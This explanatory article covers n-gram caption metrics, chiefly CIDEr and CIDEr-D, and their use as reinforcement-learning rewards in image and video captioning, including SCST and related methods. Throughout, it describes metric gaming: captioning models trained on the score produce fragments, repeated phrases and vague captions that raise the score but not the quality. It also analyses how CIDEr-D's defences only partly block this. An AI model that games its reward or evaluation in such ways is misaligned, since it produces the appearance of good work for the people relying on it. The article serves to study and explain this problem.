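# N-gram caption metrics such as CIDEr as reinforcement-learning rewards for video captioning

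## How captions are scored, and how CIDEr was built to resist gaming (2014–2015)

Video captioning is the task of writing one or more sentences that describe what happens in a video. It grew out of image captioning and kept most of its methods, including its ways of measuring success. A captioning model takes in an image or a series of video frames and writes a description one word at a time. Because human judges are slow and expensive, researchers normally use an automatic score to compare that description with reference captions, which people (usually paid online workers) wrote for the same image or clip. Most of these scores count the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that the description shares with the references.

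From 2015, researchers also began to train captioning models on such scores. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and a numerical reward makes the better-rewarded ones more probable, with the caption score as the reward. Scores rose sharply, but so did the number of captions that broke off in mid-sentence, repeated a phrase, made no sense, or were vague enough to fit almost any clip. This is metric gaming, in which the automatic score goes up while the caption gets no better for a human reader. The most popular reward was CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). Its inventors had anticipated gaming, and their original paper includes a second version, CIDEr-D, designed to resist it. The formula for CIDEr-D determines which kinds of gaming it blocks and which it still allows.

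### Models, references and datasets

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical captioning model of the period. One neural network turns the image into a list of numbers. At each step, another network uses those numbers and the words so far to give a probability to every word in its vocabulary (10,096 words in the paper's system). The caption ends when the model picks a special end-of-sentence marker. The model is usually trained with cross-entropy, which teaches it to give a high probability to each next word of a reference caption. Video models work the same way, with many frames in place of one image.

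Three datasets recur in this line of work, and COCO is the one made of images. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) asked online workers to describe all the important parts of a scene in at least eight words, leaving out unimportant details, proper names and guesses about what happened before or after. The researchers collected five captions for every image, but 40 for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images, because automatic scores tend to agree better with human judgments when there are more reference captions.

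MSR-VTT, the standard collection of short video clips, has 10,000 clips with 20 captions each, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem* (2021). Some of the original captions were identical or nearly identical, and Xu, Mei and colleagues report in the supplement to *MSR-VTT* that they later replaced these captions.

For ActivityNet Captions, introduced in *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2017), workers marked the start and end of each event in videos up to ten minutes long and wrote a sentence for each event. A sentence covers 36 seconds on average. A second worker annotated each validation and test video, but the two workers chose their own time spans, so an event often has only one sentence written for exactly that stretch of video.

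| Dataset | Material | References | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | single images | 5 per image; 40 for 5,000 test images | 11.3 words |
| MSR-VTT | 10,000 short clips | 20 per clip | 9.3 words |
| ActivityNet Captions | 20,000 videos, 3.65 events each | 1 per event; a second set for validation and test videos | 13.5 words |

The caption lengths for COCO and MSR-VTT come from *What's in a Caption?* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2022). They are counted in tokens, which are roughly words in these captions.

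How well a score matches human judgment depends a good deal on the number of references. In a pilot study for *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) found that a simple word-overlap score picked the same caption as human judges 63% of the time with one reference and 77% with five. The gains levelled off only at around 50 references. A score on MSR-VTT therefore reflects a fair sample of the ways people describe a clip, whereas a score on ActivityNet Captions can depend on one person's choice of words.

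### BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and SPICE

The survey *Video Description* (2018) lists six commonly used scores for video captions, all borrowed from machine translation or image captioning.

BLEU, a translation score from 2002, measures precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so a candidate that reads "the the the" gets credit for one "the" if no reference contains more than one. Precision alone would favour very short captions, and BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. With $P_n$ for the clipped precision on n-grams of length $n$, and $b$ for the brevity penalty, the common four-gram version is

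$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4)^{1/4}, \qquad b = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - l_{\text{ref}}/l_{\text{cand}}}\right),$$

where $l_{\text{ref}}$ and $l_{\text{cand}}$ are the total lengths of references and candidates. BLEU works tolerably over a whole test set. On a single caption it works badly, since a short sentence often shares no four-word sequence with any reference, and one zero in the product makes the whole score zero.

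ROUGE-L comes from text summarization. It finds the longest sequence of words that candidate and reference share in the same order, gaps allowed. For "a man on a horse" and "a man rides a horse" that sequence is "a man a horse", four words out of five. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall $R$, and dividing by the length of the candidate gives precision $P$. The score combines them:

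$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}.$$

Researchers submit captions to the COCO evaluation server, which scores them against private references. The server sets $\beta$ to 1.2, which gives recall slightly more weight.

METEOR tilts much further that way. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed it for translation. It aligns the single words of the two texts, and accepts a match between identical words, between words with the same stem, or between synonyms. From the aligned words it takes precision and recall and combines them in a weighted mean:

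$$F = \frac{P\,R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F\left(1 - \gamma\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{\theta}\right).$$

The bracket on the right is the fragmentation penalty, METEOR's only check on word order. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. A perfect copy is a single chunk, and scrambling its words splits it into many.

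In the 2005 version, $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\theta$ is 3. The online encyclopedia EncycloReader uses these values to score the candidate "the cat was sat on the mat" against the reference "the cat sat on the mat". All six reference words find a match, so recall is 1. Precision is 6/7, and the extra "was" splits the matches into two chunks. The final score is 0.965, so an extra, ungrammatical word lowers the score by less than 4%. Dropping a word lowers it much more. "The cat sat on mat" has perfect precision but a recall of 5/6, and $F$ falls to 0.85 even before the penalty is applied. The penalty can at most halve $F$, which happens when every matched word is its own chunk.

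SPICE came a year after the other metrics were in place on the COCO server, and it does not use n-grams. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, objected that n-gram overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for two sentences to mean the same thing. In their example, the COCO captions "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five consecutive words but describe images with little in common. SPICE uses a parser to turn each caption into a list of facts: objects (girl, court), attributes (the girl is young) and relations (the girl is on top of the court). It pools the facts from all the references and calculates precision $P$ (the share of the candidate's facts that are in the pool) and recall $R$ (the share of the pool that the candidate contains). The score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives the two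 equal weight. SPICE does not measure grammar, and Anderson and colleagues warned that a model could exploit this by listing objects, attributes and relations without forming a sentence. They suggested adding a fluency measure wherever captions might not be well formed.

All of these metrics compare one text with another. Dense video captioning also requires a model to find the events, so SODA, a later metric for that task, accounts for how well the events match.

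### CIDEr, step by step

Vedantam and colleagues instead wanted to measure consensus, meaning how close a caption comes to the way most people describe the image. They distinguished this from quality and remarked that what people like often differs from what is human-like. Judges choosing the better of two captions often favour the longer one, although people asked to describe the same image seldom write that much.

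The calculation first reduces every word to its stem, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then lists all n-grams of one to four words in the candidate and in each reference. The longer n-grams are meant to capture grammar and richer meaning.

Next, each n-gram gets a weight. With $h_k(s)$ for the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$, and $|I|$ for the number of images in the dataset, the weight is

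$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \; \log\frac{|I|}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in a reference}}.$$

The left factor is the n-gram's share of the sentence, and the right factor is its rarity. In a set of 5,000 images, an n-gram that occurs in the references of 2,500 has a rarity of log 2, about 0.7. One that occurs in the references of only five has a rarity of log 1,000, about 6.9. Rarity is a factor in both the candidate's weight and the reference's, so a match on the rare n-gram contributes about a hundred times as much as a match on the common one. An n-gram that occurs in the references of every image has a rarity of zero and contributes nothing.

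Rarity therefore depends on the dataset, so the same caption with the same references can get different scores in different collections. In aac-metrics, a library for scoring audio captions, the function in the *aac_metrics.functional.cider_d* module raises an error if it receives fewer than two items, according to the documentation.

For each length $n$, the weights of a sentence form a vector $g^n$, which can be pictured as an arrow with one axis for every n-gram. The similarity of two captions is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they contain the same weighted n-grams in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. CIDEr averages this over the $m$ references $s_1,\ldots,s_m$, and then over the four lengths:

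$$\text{CIDEr}(c,S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

CIDEr measures consensus by averaging a caption's similarity to each reference, so a caption must resemble many of them to score high. METEOR and ROUGE-L use the best match among the references, so closely matching one is enough. When Vedantam and colleagues used the best match in CIDEr instead of the average, its scores agreed slightly less well with human judgments. Removing the rarity weights reduced agreement much more.

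### The changes in CIDEr-D

Chen and colleagues describe gaming as the case where a sentence that people judge poor tends to score highly. Vedantam and colleagues expected this to happen once someone optimized a system for CIDEr, and changed the formula in three places. The result is

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\;\frac{\min\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}, \qquad \sigma = 6,$$

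where $l$ is the length of a sentence in words. The final score is again the average over $n$ from 1 to 4.

CIDEr-D removes stemming, so a word earns credit only in its exact form. Plain CIDEr reduces words to their stems before matching, so "a man ride horses" matches "a man rides a horse" on its main words, and correct endings don't raise the score.

The exponential factor penalizes differences in length. Cosine similarity depends only on proportions, so sentence length alone doesn't affect it, and Vedantam and colleagues found cases where plain CIDEr gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated words likely to be right. The penalty follows a Gaussian curve with $\sigma$ set to 6. It lowers the score by about 1% when the caption is one word longer or shorter than the reference, 12% for three words, 39% for six, and 86% for twelve. It seldom matters much for captions of about ten words,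 but it becomes severe for paragraph-length captions.

But a model can satisfy the length penalty by repeating a safe phrase until the caption has the right number of words. The last change, clipping, discourages this by using the $\min$ in the numerator to limit the credit for an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. The denominator still contains the unclipped count, so every extra repetition lowers the score.

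In the formula, $g$ contains the n-gram's share of the sentence, but the code by Lin and Vedantam, in *Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider*, multiplies rarity by the raw count. This makes no difference for plain CIDEr, since a cosine ignores scale, but it does affect clipping. The raw count fits the stated purpose of clipping better, because it caps the number of times an n-gram counts in the candidate at the number of times it occurs in the reference. The code also gives the highest possible rarity to an n-gram that appears in no reference anywhere. Such an n-gram can never match, so it only lengthens the candidate's vector and lowers the score.

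Vedantam and colleagues added the factor of 10 to bring CIDEr-D into the same numerical range as the other scores, not to prevent gaming.

### A worked example

Suppose a clip has two references, "a man rides a horse" and "a man on a brown horse". Suppose also that the word "a" occurs in the references of every clip in the dataset, so its rarity is log 1, or zero, and that every other n-gram in this example occurs in no other clip's references. Those other n-grams all have the same rarity, which cancels out of the fraction and leaves only their counts.

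The good candidate is "a man on a horse". Its single words that count are "man", "on" and "horse", and those in the first reference are "man", "rides" and "horse". Two of the three match, and each arrow has length √3, so the cosine is 2/(√3 × √3), or 0.667. Each sentence has four two-word sequences, and two of them match ("a man" and "a horse"), so the cosine is 2/(2 × 2), or 0.5. No longer sequence matches. The average over the four sequence lengths is 0.292, with no penalty because the sentences are equally long.

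The candidate's cosines with the second reference are 0.866, 0.671, 0.577 and 0.408, which average 0.631. The candidate is one word shorter than this reference, so the length penalty lowers the average to 0.622. Averaging this with the first reference's 0.292 and multiplying by 10 gives a score of 4.57. Clipping doesn't change the score because the candidate repeats no n-gram with nonzero weight.

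The gaming candidate is "a man a man a man". The only single word in it that counts is "man", which appears three times. Without clipping, its cosine with the first reference is 3/(3 × √3), or 0.577, the same as for a single "man". Clipping reduces the 3 in the numerator to 1 but leaves the denominator unchanged, so the cosine falls to 0.192. The same happens to "a man" among the two-word sequences, so clipping cuts the whole score to a third.

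A third candidate, the fragment "a man", shows what each defence does. All figures in the table include the factor of 10.

| Candidate | No defences | Length penalty only | Length penalty and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man on a horse | 4.61 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| a man | 2.53 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| a man a man a man | 2.33 | 2.31 | 0.77 |

Without the length penalty or clipping, the fragment scores higher than the repetition. With the length penalty alone, the repetition scores higher, so padding the fragment with copies of itself raises its score. Clipping removes that gain. Under the full formula, however, the fragment still gets almost half the score of the good caption, though it is two words long and describes almost nothing. Both words are likely to match the references, and the penalty for being three or four words short is small. CIDEr-D has no term for whether a caption is a complete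 sentence.

Even with clipping, a caption can lose more of its score for being too short than for repeating words when the references are long. Oliveira dos Santos (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, found that models optimized for CIDEr-D repeated the same word several times to reach the length of the reference.

### Why a score of 1.063 appears as 106.3

Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D for the COCO evaluation server, and papers that report "CIDEr" on COCO generally mean CIDEr-D. They also tend to multiply every score by 100. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR run from 0 to 1, so their multiplied scores look like percentages. CIDEr-D runs from 0 to 10, so its maximum becomes 1,000. When Rennie and colleagues report 106.3, the scorer's output was 1.063, and the average similarity between candidate and reference was about 0.106 before CIDEr-D multiplied it by 10.

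Such a low number is normal, because people describe the same picture in very different words. Chen and colleagues collected one additional human caption for each test image and scored it as if a model had written it. It received 0.854 against five references and 0.910 against forty, or 85.4 and 91.0 on the scale later papers use. The maximum on that scale is not 100, so a model can score 106.3. Such a score means that its captions share more weighted n-grams with the references than another person's typically would.

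### How well CIDEr agreed with people

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on pairs of captions. Workers saw one reference and two candidates, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. The researchers repeated this for 48 references per image and counted the candidate chosen more often as the human choice. CIDEr made the same choice in 84% of pairs, on both photographs and clip-art scenes, and did better than BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. In a separate test, human judges and CIDEr each predicted the consensus from half of the references. People reached 90% on the photographs and 83% on the clip art, while CIDEr reached 82% on both.

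The 84% for photographs is an average over easy and hard pairs. CIDEr was right 99.7% of the time when one of the two captions belonged to a different image, but only 72.2% of the time when both were machine-written and described the same image. The 72.2% was the best result of any score in the test, though random guessing would get 50%. This harder comparison is the relevant one for reinforcement learning, because training compares a model's own captions for a single image.

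The CIDEr paper also ranked five captioning systems by how often each beat the others. The rankings by CIDEr and by human judges had a correlation of 0.98. A high correlation is not hard to reach with only five systems and large differences between the best and the worst.

Anderson and colleagues found much weaker results for CIDEr on the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, which had fifteen competing systems plus human captions. They compared metric scores with the share of each system's captions that judges rated as good as a person's or better. CIDEr's correlation with that share was 0.43, too weak to be statistically significant with so few systems, while SPICE's was 0.88. The human captions ranked seventh by CIDEr score, although the judges ranked them first.

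Part of the gap arises because the raters were asked different questions. Workers in the CIDEr study compared sentences with other sentences, as CIDEr does, while the challenge judges rated captions as descriptions of an image. CIDEr's correlation rose to 0.65 when Anderson and colleagues used the challenge's question about similarity to a human description, and it was 0.81 for the question about correctness. CIDEr therefore tracked correctness better than overall quality. Its correlation with ratings of detail was slightly negative and not significant.

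Human captions also scored low outside that contest. Chan and colleagues scored held-out human captions against the remaining references in several datasets, and leading models outscored the human captions on COCO, MSR-VTT and the older video dataset MSVD. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the references. A person writes one of many possible descriptions, which may differ greatly from the rest. A model can follow the simple patterns that many references share, and the researchers suspect that the models learned to do this.

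Vedantam and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.94 between the sentence rankings of CIDEr-D and the original CIDEr, and concluded that CIDEr-D kept the merits of CIDEr while being harder to game. The correlation is good evidence for the first claim, but it does not show that CIDEr-D is harder to game. The ranked sentences were human-written references, each scored against the others for the same image. People do not write "a man a man a man", so there was almost no repetition for the clipping to penalise, and a high correlation was to be expected whether or not the defences worked.

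The agreement with human judges has the same limit. The machine captions in the CIDEr study came from five systems that were older than the score, so they could not have been tuned to it. Among captions like those, a high CIDEr score usually means that the system described the image much as people do. Vedantam and colleagues did not train a model to maximize either version of the score, so they did not measure what a high score would mean for captions from a model trained that way.

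## Training on the score itself: from REINFORCE to self-critical sequence training (2015–2017)

Researchers first used caption scores as rewards to fix two faults in cross-entropy training. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described both and proposed reinforcement learning as the remedy. By spring 2017, a simpler version of this method, self-critical sequence training (SCST), had produced the best scores on the COCO server, using CIDEr-D as the reward.

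### Two complaints about cross-entropy

Cross-entropy training adds up a penalty for each word of a reference caption. With $w^*_1,\ldots,w^*_T$ for the words of the reference and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable weights, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1,\ldots,w^*_{t-1}).$$

A reference word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the total.

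During training, the model predicts each word by continuing from the preceding words of the reference caption. At test time there is no reference, so it continues from the words it has already written. If one of them is wrong, the model has to continue from a beginning unlike any in the training captions, which can lead to more mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch between training and testing exposure bias.

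*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* proposed an earlier remedy, which sometimes gives the model its own previous word as input instead of the reference word, and does so more often as training goes on. The target word still comes from the reference, so the model can learn to predict a word that doesn't fit what it has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

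The other complaint is that cross-entropy differs from the measures used to judge captions. It checks one word at a time and gives no credit for a good alternative to the reference's word, while CIDEr scores a finished caption against several references. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, found signs of this mismatch when they prepared their entry for the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. Greedy decoding writes a caption by taking the most probable word at every step, while beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial captions and extends all of them. A wider beam usually finds captions with a higher overall probability, so it should also find better ones if probability is a good guide to quality. But CIDEr was highest with a beam of 3, and narrowing the beam from 20 to 3 gained more than two BLEU-4 points. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that either their model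 had overfitted or probability was the wrong thing to maximize.

Ordinary training cannot maximize CIDEr directly. It adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in that weight would affect the score. Such a change shifts the word probabilities a little, but the caption stays the same until another word becomes the most probable. The score is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its slope gives no useful information about how to adjust the weights.

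### The policy gradient for a caption

Reinforcement learning gets around this by maximizing the average score of all the captions that the model might write. Let $p_\theta(w)$ be the probability that the model produces the whole caption $w$ when it draws each word at random according to its own probabilities. Let $r(w)$ be the reward for that caption, such as its CIDEr-D score. The expected reward is

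$$J(\theta) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w).$$

The score of any particular caption is a fixed number, but the probability of the caption changes smoothly with $\theta$, so $J$ has a slope:

$$\nabla J = \sum_w r(w)\,\nabla p_\theta(w) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w).$$

The gradient of the expected score is a sum over all possible captions. No computer could add it up, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ captions of ten words. The identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ turns the sum into an average over captions that the model itself writes, which sampling can estimate. The training program draws one caption, scores it, and multiplies the score by $\nabla \log p$, the direction in weight space that makes the caption more probable. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. It treats the scorer as a black box, so any metric can serve as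 the reward.

An estimate from a single sample is very noisy. CIDEr-D is never negative, so plain REINFORCE pushes every sampled caption up or leaves it alone, and bad captions lose probability only because good ones get a harder push. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption, the expected gradient stays the same, because the term that contains $b$ averages to zero:

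$$\sum_w p_\theta(w)\, b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w) = b \sum_w \nabla p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla \sum_w p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all captions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, and the slope of a constant is zero.

The benefit of a baseline is easy to see in a model with only two possible captions. In this example, each caption has a probability of one half, their rewards are 1.20 and 0.70, and increasing a single weight makes the better one more probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight is then +0.5 for the better caption and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, the estimated gradient is 0.60 when the model samples the better caption and −0.35 when it samples the worse one. The average, 0.125, is correct, but half of the updates go in the wrong direction. Subtracting a baseline of 0.95 from each reward changes the estimates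 to 0.25 × 0.5 and −0.25 × −0.5. Both equal 0.125, so every update matches the true gradient. Real models have far too many possible captions for a baseline to remove all the noise, but a good one removes much of it.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from random starting weights. A new model writes random words, so nearly all its captions score close to zero and it has almost no reward to learn from. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts with ordinary cross-entropy training and then brings in the reward gradually. At first the model writes only the last two or three words of each sentence itself and receives a reward for the result, while still training with cross-entropy on the earlier words. After some passes through the data, it writes another two or three words itself, and so on until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.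 The baseline comes from a small linear model that learns to predict the reward from the captioning network's internal state.

With greedy decoding, MIXER improved scores on three tasks. With BLEU as the reward, BLEU-4 rose from 27.8 to 29.2 on COCO captions and from 17.7 to 20.7 on German–English translation. For newspaper headlines, the reward was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output, and it rose from 13.0 to 16.2. A method similar to scheduled sampling reached 28.2 on captions and 20.1 on translation, so MIXER beat the best alternative by a large margin only on headlines.

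The headline task also gave early evidence that training on one score can lower another. Cross-entropy training reached a BLEU score of 8.16, and training on BLEU raised it to 9.32. Training on ROUGE-2 instead gave a BLEU score of only 5.80, even though both metrics count word sequences shared with the same references.

### Self-critical sequence training

MIXER needs a second model to predict the reward, and poor predictions slow training. Rennie and colleagues replaced the prediction with the measured score of the caption that the model would write at test time. For each training image, SCST takes four steps.

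1. The model writes a caption $\hat{w}$ by greedy decoding.
2. The model writes another caption $w^s$ by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
3. The scorer computes CIDEr-D for both captions against the image's references.
4. If the sampled caption scored higher than the greedy one, the update makes its words more probable. If it scored lower, the update makes them less probable.

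The greedy caption does not depend on the random draws, so it meets the condition for a baseline. It requires one extra pass through the network and no training of its own. It also ties training to test conditions, because training raises the probability only of captions that score higher than the model's current test-time output.

Before the model picks word $t$, it computes a number for every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers, $s_t$, into probabilities $p_t$. With $\mathbf{1}_{w^s_t}$ for a vector that has a 1 at the sampled word and 0 everywhere else, the slope of the loss is

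$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}_{w^s_t}\big).$$

The right-hand bracket is the gradient cross-entropy training would use if the sampled word were the correct answer. SCST therefore treats the model's own caption as a reference and gives it a weight that can be positive or negative.

Suppose that the sampled caption scores 1.20 and the greedy caption 0.95 (papers would report these as 120 and 95), so the weight is the difference, 0.25. For the third word, the model gave "rides" a probability of 0.2, "sits" 0.5 and "stands" 0.3, and "rides" was sampled. The slope for "rides" is 0.25 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.20. For "sits" it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and for "stands" 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Training moves against the slope, so with a step size of 1, the number for "rides" goes up by 0.20, and the numbers for "sits" and "stands" go down by 0.125 and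 0.075. Real steps are much smaller, and they change the network's weights instead of changing these numbers directly. The table gives the new probabilities, along with those that would result if the sampled caption had scored 0.70.

| Third word | Before | After a sample scoring 1.20 | After a sample scoring 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rides (sampled) | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.155 |
| sits | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.538 |
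| stands | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.307 |

Every word of the sampled caption gets the same weight of 0.25. The score may have gone up entirely because of "rides", but the update also favours each "a" and any mistakes in the caption. Many samples are needed to distinguish the words that raise the score from those that happen to appear beside them. When the sampled caption is identical to the greedy one, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

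### Results on COCO

Rennie and colleagues trained on 113,287 COCO images and tested on 5,000 others. They first trained each model with cross-entropy, drawing up to a quarter of the input words from the model's own predictions, and then with SCST, using CIDEr-D as the reward. MIXER's gradual schedule proved unnecessary on this dataset, as the model could generate whole captions itself from the start of the reinforcement learning stage.

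The simplest model in "Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" compresses the image into a single vector and uses it once, before generating the first word. Training this model with CIDEr as the reward raised its CIDEr score with greedy decoding from 90.9 to 106.3. Most of the gain came from using CIDEr as a reward, rather than from the specific reinforcement-learning method.

| Training of the simplest model | CIDEr |
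|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 |
| Cross-entropy, with beam search at test time | 94.0 |
| CIDEr reward, no baseline | 101.9 |
| CIDEr reward, learned baseline (MIXER) | 104.9 |
| CIDEr reward, greedy baseline (SCST) | 106.3 |

Training on the reward without any baseline accounts for 11.0 of the 15.4 points, adding the learned baseline for another 3.0, and switching to a greedy baseline for 1.4. The greedy baseline made even less difference for a stronger model, which can attend to different parts of the image as it generates a caption. Over four training runs, that model averaged 113.2 with the learned baseline and 113.8 with SCST, so SCST's main advantage over MIXER was its simplicity.

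Beam search added 3.1 points after cross-entropy training but nothing after SCST. SCST tends to concentrate probability on a few captions, which leaves less for beam search to improve. For one test image, an ensemble of attention models generated "a white bird flying over a body of water" after both kinds of training, but the geometric mean of its word probabilities was 63% after cross-entropy and 98% after SCST.

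On the COCO evaluation server, an ensemble of four attention models raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. The leaderboard listed the previous best entry as "Watson Multimodal", part of the name of the IBM group where Rennie and colleagues worked, so the earlier record was probably their own. The other scores rose much less: BLEU-4 from 34.3 to 35.2, ROUGE-L from 55.2 to 56.3, and METEOR from 26.6 to 27.0.

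### Other baselines, and credit for single words

Actor-critic methods try to improve on giving every word of a caption the same weight. The captioning model is the actor, and a second network, the critic, learns to predict the final score from an unfinished caption. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016), Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues introduced the approach for text generation and used it to improve German–English translation. Their critic also receives the reference output, which is available during training.

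Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2017), in *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, applied the idea to COCO. They weighted each word by the caption's final score minus the score the critic predicted just before that word, whereas SCST gives every word in a caption the same weight. Suppose the critic predicts 1.0 at the start of a caption, the model then writes the wrong noun, and the prediction falls to 0.6. If the finished caption scores 0.65, the wrong noun gets a weight of 0.65 − 1.0, or −0.35. The next word gets 0.65 − 0.6, or +0.05, because the caption scored slightly above the lowered prediction.

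Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same base model. Cross-entropy training reached 100.7, SCST 114.0 and the actor-critic method 116.2, so SCST's reward training added 13.3 points and credit for single words added another 2.2. When the actor and critic both started from random weights, each gave the other useless signals, so Zhang and colleagues had to train the actor with cross-entropy, then the critic on the actor's captions, and then the two together.

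Single words can also be credited without a critic. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, stop at intervals within a sampled caption, let the model complete it in five ways, and average the scores. The words in each interval get credit for the change in that average. They report better results on COCO than with SCST or a learned critic. Rennie and colleagues had tried something similar, with a baseline that keeps the sampled words so far and completes the caption greedily, but found no significant gain.

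A simpler improvement changes only the baseline and keeps the equal weights. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) samples five captions for each image and compares each caption's score with the average of the other four. This beat the greedy baseline on every model tested and with different random seeds. The average has to include enough captions, since a baseline from only one other sample did worse than the greedy caption. GRPO, which researchers now use to train video-language models, also compares each output with others sampled for the same input.

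### How CIDEr became the standard reward

REINFORCE works with any score, so Rennie and colleagues trained their simplest model on each of the four metrics in turn. The table's rows are training methods and its columns are test scores, with the highest score in each column in bold.

| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
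| Cross-entropy, beam search | 94.0 | 25.2 | 52.6 | 29.6 |
| CIDEr | **106.3** | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | **25.9** | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | **55.4** | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | **33.2** |

Each metric is highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also gives the second-best score on each of the other three metrics, and CIDEr is the only reward that beats cross-entropy with beam search on all four. Training on BLEU or ROUGE-L improves all four scores over greedy cross-entropy, but the METEOR scores are lower than those of cross-entropy with beam search.

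Compared with no reinforcement learning, training on METEOR raises METEOR by 1.8 points but lowers every other metric, with CIDEr falling 10.4 points to 80.5. METEOR puts most of its weight on recall, so a model can raise its score by adding words that might match. CIDEr-D penalizes such additions.

CIDEr's broad effect probably has a similar explanation. It covers sequences of one to four words, as BLEU does, and its cosine falls when a caption omits n-grams from the reference or adds others. A caption that gains on CIDEr therefore usually gains on the other scores too. But all four metrics compare a caption's words with the same references, so their agreement is weak evidence that the captions improved for a reader. Rennie and colleagues did not report ratings by human judges.

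For a team that wanted a high place on the leaderboard, though, the choice was easy. The organizers of the 2015 challenge had ranked the teams by CIDEr, as Vinyals and colleagues note, and training on CIDEr improved the other columns at no extra cost. Rennie and colleagues also tried to train on several metrics at once and could not beat CIDEr alone overall. (Others did combine metrics, as in SPIDEr, which adds SPICE to CIDEr.)

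Other groups soon adopted the method. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) introduced a model, usually called Up-Down, that attends to individual objects in the image. An ensemble of four Up-Down models, trained with a CIDEr reward, beat every other entry on the COCO server on all reported metrics in July 2017. Leading systems of 2020 and 2021 still used a CIDEr reward in the final stage of training.

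### Scoring higher than people

All these systems outscored the additional human captions that Chen and colleagues collected for COCO. The table compares those captions with three systems on the same server. The forty-reference scores for SCST and Up-Down come from a comparison in *Scene-based Factored Attention for Image Captioning* (2019), and the 2015 system's score comes from Zhang and colleagues.

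| Captions | Training | CIDEr, 5 references | CIDEr, 40 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | none | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| Vinyals and colleagues, 2015 challenge | cross-entropy with scheduled sampling | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| SCST ensemble | CIDEr reward | 114.7 | 116.7 |
| Up-Down ensemble | CIDEr reward | 117.9 | 120.5 |

With forty references, a person's unusual but accurate wording is more likely to match one, and the human score rises more than the others. SCST's lead over the human score shrinks from 29.3 points to 25.7, so a shortage of references explains only a small part of that lead.

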